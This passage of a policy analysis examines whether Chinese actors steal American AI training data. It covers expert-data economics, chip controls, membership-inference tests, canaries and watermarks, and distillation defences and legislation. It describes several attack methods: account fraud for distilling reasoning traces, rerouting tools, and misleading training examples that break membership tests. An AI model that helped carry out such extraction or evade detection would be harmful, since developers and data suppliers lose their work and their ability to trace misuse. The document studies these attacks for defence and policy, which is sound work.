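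Stealing the pretraining collection would lose money because the thief could get most of it free. It would also be hard to copy unnoticed, since transferring its 36.5 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than three days at full speed.

Military sensor data ranks far above the other kinds, even if only a tenth of it is usable. Recordings of American submarines or radar readings of American aircraft are not for sale, and China might need years of patrols to collect its own. But the US military and its contractors hold most of this data, so a spy who wanted it would have little reason to attack Mercor or OpenAI.

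The result for expert data depends heavily on who steals it. If exposure would cost a large company like Alibaba $200 million in lost foreign business, the same 5% risk would make R $10 million and the theft would lose $6 million. An intelligence service has less to lose, since other governments already accuse it of hacking. But it doesn't sell language models, so it would have to pass the data to a developer, which would carry the commercial risk.

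### Weights and chips as alternatives

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists what China may want to steal from American AI companies: model weights, training algorithms, unwritten knowledge of how to train models, and chips. The list does not include training data, although Lohn also discusses training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones.

Model weights would be more useful to steal than training data for most purposes. A thief with enough chips could run the model without paying for its training. The thief could also use it to produce training data, including full reasoning traces and the probability of every token, and the owner could not stop this by closing accounts. One successful theft of weights could therefore replace a distillation campaign and some purchases of expert data. Expert data has the advantage that developers can add it to models of their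 own design.

When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic was not offering its Mythos model to the public, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. American developers also had lists of thousands of newly discovered security flaws, and a spy might break in just to get those lists.

Chips can't be copied, but they are useful for every stage of training and for serving customers. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) describes Chinese companies buying large numbers of advanced chips legally and smuggling in restricted ones. Lohn estimates that the smuggled chips are worth billions of dollars, several times the reported yearly spending on American data. This is some evidence that Chinese developers feel the shortage of chips more than the shortage of data, although the sums can't be compared directly because chips are so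 expensive.

China turns down some American AI products it could get. It blocks American chatbots, and the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had not bought any of the chips covered by a recent relaxation of export rules. Lohn argues that the party accepts shortages now to build up domestic industry, and fears depending on foreign systems that others could cut off or that might carry their designers' political views.

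The last fear also applies to training data. Hoffman explains that Chinese standards for high-quality data sets require a "correct" viewpoint and exclude anything that violates "socialist core values". A developer that followed them would have to filter American material on history, politics or law, which increases K. Programming tasks would need much less filtering.

### Do chip controls make stolen data more valuable?

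The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. One argument is that these restrictions make stolen data more valuable, because a developer that can't buy more chips can still train on better examples. Staheli gives this argument some support, telling USCC that Chinese developers partly make up for scarce computing through efficient engineering and by copying leading models. In *Two Loops* (2026), USCC makes a related point about data from China's own factories, which it expects to depend less and less on access to the best chips.

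The usual reply is that data is no use without the computing power to train on it. This is right about pretraining. A standard approximation for the number of calculations is

computing = 6 × weights × tokens

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to halve the size of its model if it trains on twice as much text. If it already has as much text as its chips can process, it would gain almost nothing from stealing an archive of ordinary web pages. Replacing poor text with better text takes no extra computing power, but developers can make much of that improvement by filtering the text they already have.

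The reply is much weaker for expert data. If a developer makes 16 attempts at each of the 20,000 tasks in the table, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the total is 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2% of what DeepSeek's systems generated in one day in early 2025. Adjusting the weights takes additional computing, and developers usually go through the tasks several times, but a company of DeepSeek's size could do all of this.

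Chip controls therefore probably make expert data and good reasoning traces more valuable, and bulk text less valuable. They also make stolen weights more valuable, because a thief who has the weights can skip pretraining.

The timing of known thefts can't show how large this effect is. Hackers took the Equifax and Marriott records years before the controls, and US agencies say the distillation campaigns began in late 2024. This order fits the argument, but ChatGPT was released within two months of the first controls. Chinese developers therefore lost access to the best chips at about the same time as American models became worth copying, and either change could explain the campaigns.

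### Reasons to doubt a strong data motive

The strongest claims about China's motive come from people who advise Congress. Joseph Lin, who runs Twenty Technologies, described a "state-directed" effort to turn data into intelligence, economic leverage, better AI, political pressure and an advantage in war. In its August brief, USCC writes of China "acquiring as much foreign data as possible", but the brief doesn't cover hacking, so it offers little evidence on theft.

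The commission has an interest in the argument because it wants Congress to consider a national data strategy. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a critical Chinese account of the brief, quotes the analyst Denis Simon, who says Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. This is a reason to check the commission's interpretations, but many of its figures come from Chinese officials and researchers.

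Chinese developers have also made a lot of progress through their own research. Recorded Future describes how DeepSeek reduced the memory its models need, programmed Nvidia's chips at a lower level than usual, and introduced a reinforcement learning method that Alibaba then adopted. None of these advances required American data. In 2025, Recorded Future predicted that China was unlikely to overtake the United States by 2030, and gave computing capacity as a main constraint. Chinese developers may still want American data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both appear in Anthropic's accusations, and a developer with efficient software can get more out of each stolen example.

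Synthetic data, which models or simulations generate, weakens China's motive for seeking American data more in some fields than in others. The National Data Administration's draft promotes it where real data is scarce or expensive, and Alibaba was reportedly exploring it by 2025. It works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In medicine, a model that lacks the information that two drugs interact can't reliably generate the rubric for a question about them, so a developer would still need doctors to write it.

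Expert data also goes out of date. If the tasks in the table lost half their value every six months, a thief who took that long to use them would lose money, because the benefit would fall from $4.5 million to $2.25 million while the costs stayed at $2.5 million. A question loses its value when newer models already answer it correctly and learn nothing from it, even though the medical facts in its rubric stay true for much longer. But Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind American ones, according to Lohn, so a question that no longer challenges OpenAI's latest model could still be useful to a Chinese developer.

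General industrial espionage is also enough to explain most of the break-ins. Lohn's examples go back more than twenty years to Titan Rain, a series of Chinese attacks on the US government and defence contractors, and include Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 described AI as the latest target of decades of technology theft, while others warned against broad measures aimed at China. Given this history, we would expect Chinese hackers to attack American AI companies even if they had no interest in training data. Signs that the hackers had searched for rubrics or graded tasks would be much better evidence of a data motive than the attack itself.

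The two motives may become harder to separate as companies write down more of their knowledge for AI agents to use. Lohn cites the machines that make the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints aren't enough to build one, and keeping it running takes experience that engineers used to carry in their heads. A record of an agent helping those engineers find a fault would be a trade secret that a Chinese chipmaker could want, and also a worked example that an AI developer could use to train a model.

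## Protecting training data and detecting its use after a theft

A data supplier whose files are stolen can't search the computers of developers who might have bought them, but it can often query their models. Researchers have devised several ways to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. These tests are far more convincing if the supplier prepared its files for them before the theft.

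### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Training a model on a passage raises the probability it assigns to the passage's tokens, so the model should predict that passage better than a similar one it wasn't trained on. Membership inference tests for this difference. The tester measures the model's loss on the passage, which is the quantity that training reduces, and concludes that the model was trained on the passage if the loss is below a cutoff. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains that some versions also subtract a second model's loss on the same passage, because some sentences are easy for any model to predict.

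Testing whether a model was trained on a single passage is usually little better than guessing. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose developers publish all their pretraining data, so the researchers could count how many copies of a sentence each family was trained on and check whether the family trained on more copies predicted it better. Between 1 and 1,000 copies, any difference was within random noise. A stolen question that appeared a few times in a large pretraining collection would almost certainly go undetected.

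The test works better on a model with little training data for its size. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the test failed for the average text once the data set was too large, but it scored a near-perfect 0.97 on some of the researchers' models, even though they could not extract any of the text. This is somewhat encouraging for owners of expert data, because the later stages of training use small collections and often repeat them several times.

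Testers can also pool weak signals from many items, which *Excess Separability* (2026) describes as a much easier statistical problem than judging one item. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester scores every item in the suspect collection and in a comparison collection that the model can't have seen, then compares the average scores with a t-test. At the paper's threshold of 0.01, the test would wrongly flag a model that hadn't seen the suspect collection at most 1% of the time.

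That error rate holds only if the two collections are alike in every other way. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can't guarantee this for ordinary public text. Articles published after a model's training, for example, mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A model can also learn about a text from other sources. One that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still predict "Potter" after "Harry", because many web pages discuss the books.

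Unpublished expert data avoids much of this problem. A supplier could pick one question in ten at random from every batch and keep them on a separate machine for later comparison. Nobody would have quoted or reviewed the other questions online. But a rival that distilled Claude might learn indirectly from tasks that Anthropic had bought legitimately, and the test might not distinguish this from training on stolen files.

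### Planted codes and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random codes, often called canaries, because the owner can then calculate the risk of a false accusation. Suppose a supplier picks a nine-digit number at random and writes it in its files as a reference number. After a theft, it measures the suspect model's loss on that number and on other numbers it could have picked, and sorts them all from lowest to highest. The test statistic is the real number's rank in the list. If the model never saw the files, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere, so

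chance of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of candidates and the supplier makes an accusation only if the rank is k or better.

A model that has never seen the number should give each digit a probability of about 0.1. Each digit then adds 2.3 to the loss, for a total of about 20.7 if each of the nine digits is one token. A supplier might test its number against 9,999 random alternatives and find that their losses range from 18 to 23, while the real number's loss is 14. The real number would then rank first of 10,000, which would happen in at most one in 10,000 tests if the model had never seen it. A rank of 300th would be much weaker evidence, because the number would rank that high in up to 3% of such tests.

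One copy of a code may leave no detectable trace, and a thief can easily find and delete a code that appears in every file. The supplier can instead put a different code in each of several hundred records and average the results. If a model was not trained on the stolen records, the codes should on average be halfway down their lists. If 400 codes averaged 45% of the way down, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 3,000 tests. Giving each customer different codes would also help show whose copy had leaked.

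A statistical watermark spreads a signal through the wording of a text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software favours green words when either kind would do. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, testers can detect this preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

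*LexiMark* (2025) marks existing text by replacing some of its words. It detected the use of marked data at an error rate below 5% by comparing 50 records that might have been in the training data with 50 that were not, even when the model had trained on only 35% of the marked collection. That error rate is low enough for deciding which developers to investigate, but not for naming one in public. A supplier that tested 20 models that had not used its data would have a 64% chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer at a 5% error rate, compared with 0.2% at an error rate of one in 10,000. Replacing words is also risky in a medical rubric, where a near-synonym can change which answers earn points.

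Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that many Chinese models carry the watermarks of American ones, MeriTalk reports. *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft* notes that he named no companies and gave no technical evidence. Even a genuine watermark would not by itself prove deliberate copying, because a developer can pick up some American model outputs from ordinary web pages. It also would not show that anyone stole files from a supplier, because it is evidence only about model outputs.

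### Access to the model, and how a thief can hide the source

Loss tests need the probability of every token. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with published weights. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can check those models more thoroughly than Claude or GPT. If a developer offers only a chat service, the tester may see nothing but text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only text. The tester gives the model the opening of a document many times and measures how closely the continuations match the original. Outsiders can't test a model that an army or intelligence service keeps to itself.

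The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues suggest using an unpredictable passage of about 50 tokens or more, and a prompt short enough that the model can't copy the answer from it. DFRLab found this kind of evidence when it recovered a Russian propaganda article from Llama 3.1.

A thief can defeat many of these tests by asking another model to rewrite the stolen text. The new version might contain the same legal problem and the same correct answer, but none of the original sentences. Translation into Chinese would probably erase a watermark in the choice of English words, but a number planted as a code could survive unless the thief suspected it was there and deleted it.

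Some researchers have proposed counting a close paraphrase as a match. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found that this does not make the tests reliable either. By adding misleading examples to the training data, they made existing tests perform much worse than random guessing. They also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to such tampering.

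Reinforcement learning can hide the source of stolen data even if the thief doesn't rewrite it. The model trains on its own answers, with the question serving only as input, and a separate judge grades those answers against the rubric. A code hidden in the rubric would never enter the model's training text. Graded tasks are among the most valuable expert data to steal and probably among the hardest to trace. A supplier could try planting a few decoy tasks whose rubrics reward a harmless habit, such as listing drugs in reverse alphabetical order, and tell its paying customers to delete them. If a rival's model then showed several of these habits, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

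None of the tests can show how a developer got the data. Several companies may have bought the same tasks legally, so the owner also needs sales records or evidence of the intrusion. A negative result doesn't clear the developer, since the test may have missed the data.

### Why data is harder to guard than weights

Model weights are large files that only computers need to read. A developer can keep them on a limited number of machines, restrict how fast data leaves those machines, and still serve millions of customers, who send requests and get answers without having access to the files.

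Expert data can't stay behind such a barrier while people are making it. Contractors write it on their own computers, reviewers check it, and the supplier's staff package it for the customer, whose engineers may copy it several times for different experiments. Anyone who can read a rubric on a screen can photograph it. The files are also small enough to leave a network without noticeably increasing traffic.

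The more organisations hold the data, the more likely it is to leak, even if each one is careful. If n organisations each have a chance p of leaking the data in a year, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an assumed 2% risk for each holder, the combined risk is about 4% for two holders and 18% for ten. In practice the risks are not independent, because suppliers use many of the same programs, and the Mercor breach began through one such program.

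Model outputs are harder still to protect, because selling them is the developer's business.

### Measures at suppliers and developers

A supplier that waited a day before installing new software releases would have avoided the LiteLLM attack, because the altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes. However, waiting would also delay genuine security fixes by a day. Suppliers can also limit the damage from a break-in by giving each customer separate storage and keys, showing contractors only the tasks they are working on, and deleting finished work after delivery. These measures make sense, but there appears to be no public comparison of suppliers that use them with suppliers that don't. Monitoring contractors is less clearly useful, because it produces sensitive screenshots that could also be stolen.

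Developers have published more about how they protect model outputs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and checks identities more strictly on the routes that fraudsters use most. These measures have had mixed results at best, since new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarises a House committee report, which found that Chinese users kept their access after American developers tightened their rules. The committee examined two free programs for rerouting requests, which people had copied and modified about 11,000 times.

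*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" in October 2026, a function that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning traces. It is too new for there to be much evidence of how well it works. A safeguard on one model can also shift extraction to another, as when Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model.

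The agencies behind the September advisory recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing, and subtly altering answers when a developer suspects distillation (summarised by MeriTalk). Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data without revealing that the developer had noticed, but they could also harm honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts but also flags 1% of the others. About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would then be innocent, and some might belong to programmers or doctors who relied on the answers. A developer would need much stronger evidence than a single flag before altering answers.

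### The April memorandum and the bulk data rule

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, deals with model outputs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out its four commitments:

- share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including who is behind them and how they work
- help companies coordinate their defences with one another
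- develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

Only the last of these could lead to penalties, and it doesn't commit the government to any specific action. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific accountability mechanisms and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. A later national security memorandum also called for partnerships with companies to counter malicious distillation, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*.

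Coordination between companies is difficult because competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about the law has limited what they share. Just Security argues that regulators should reassure the companies with a statement like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. This would help with little downside, since sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network seems unlikely to harm competition.

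The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since 8 April 2025, bars American companies from selling or licensing large collections of certain personal data about Americans to China, Russia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Venezuela, or to people and companies with specified ties to those countries. The limit is 100,000 people for combinations of identifiers such as Social Security and account numbers, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 1,000 for biometric data such as fingerprints. Removing the names doesn't exempt a collection. Some hiring, supplier and investment agreements that would give access to such data are legal only if the company follows federal security requirements.

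The rule closes a legal route to the data but does little about theft, and it would not have stopped the Equifax hackers. It protects some training data, such as hospital scans, because they are also health records. But it doesn't prevent Mercor from selling a rubric about contract law to a Chinese developer, because the rubric contains no personal data.

### Bills and sanctions

The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that extract the capabilities of closed American models, and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would also vote on adding organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. As introduced,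 the bill limits that vote to attacks after the first assessment, so Alibaba's campaign of May to July 2026 would not trigger it. The president could still block the property of organisations responsible for earlier attacks but would not have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to attach it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), and it appears not to have become law by early December.

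Other proposals are milder or less specific. Two House members proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary guidance on stopping distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Two senators introduced four bills in August on export controls, tracking China's AI capabilities and protecting American technology from espionage (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026).

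The government can already impose penalties but has been slow to use them against distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not added any company to the list for distillation, according to Zhou.

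Zhipu's case raises doubt that listing alone would work. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges in June and July 2026 to it. Listing may make American chips harder to obtain, but a company that already uses false identities can continue to use them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly protects |
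|---|---|---|
| April memorandum | In effect, with no penalties of its own | Model outputs |
| Bulk data rule | In force | Personal records, against sale |
| H.R. 8283 | Apparently still pending | Model outputs |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed | Model outputs |
| Entity List for distillation | No listing by mid-October | Model outputs |
| Sanctions for theft of trade secrets | Used in October over Google's files | Secret files, which could include training data |

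The new measures therefore do little for a supplier whose rubrics are stolen. It would have to rely mostly on older laws against hacking and the theft of trade secrets. Those laws may apply more clearly to stolen rubrics than to distillation. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs count as trade secrets, and developers sell those outputs to customers. Unpublished tasks in a supplier's protected files are much more like the chip designs Linwei Ding took from Google. But the supplier would still have to identify the thief, and prosecutors can rarely bring a hacker in China to court.

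### Objections to the rules on distillation

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects that it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. As introduced, the bill treats extraction as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on a model's outputs. Any foreign organisation that does one of these things becomes an "entity of concern". A Canadian university that used its own name, paid its bill and trained a small research model on a few thousand GPT answers could therefore qualify. Officials probably wouldn't sanction it, but its lawyers might still advise against the project.

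Distillation is common in ordinary research, including the Olmo team's. Maldonado would limit the bill to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. This narrower bill would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes.

H.R. 8283 would not cover the use of outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, to start the later training of its Inkling model. The bill protects only closed models with American owners and applies only to foreign organisations. Asia Times reports that critics see the company's use of these outputs as the same practice Washington has threatened to punish. That criticism goes too far, and the example is better evidence of a double standard. PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026)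 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly called it "ironic" that developers claim the right to train on public data and then restrict distillation.

Maldonado also worries that the public list of attackers would depend on accusations by AI companies, and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. These summaries would protect the accused and help outsiders judge the companies' claims. Sanctions could also affect American businesses that didn't distil anything. Cloud hosts would have to screen their customers more closely, and Just Security notes that full sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese open models.

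Technical defences also hinder research. Developers can make distillation harder by hiding reasoning traces and token probabilities, but researchers use the probabilities to study how models behave. Owners of stolen data also need the probabilities for the most sensitive tests of whether a model was trained on that data, so hiding them makes such training harder to detect.
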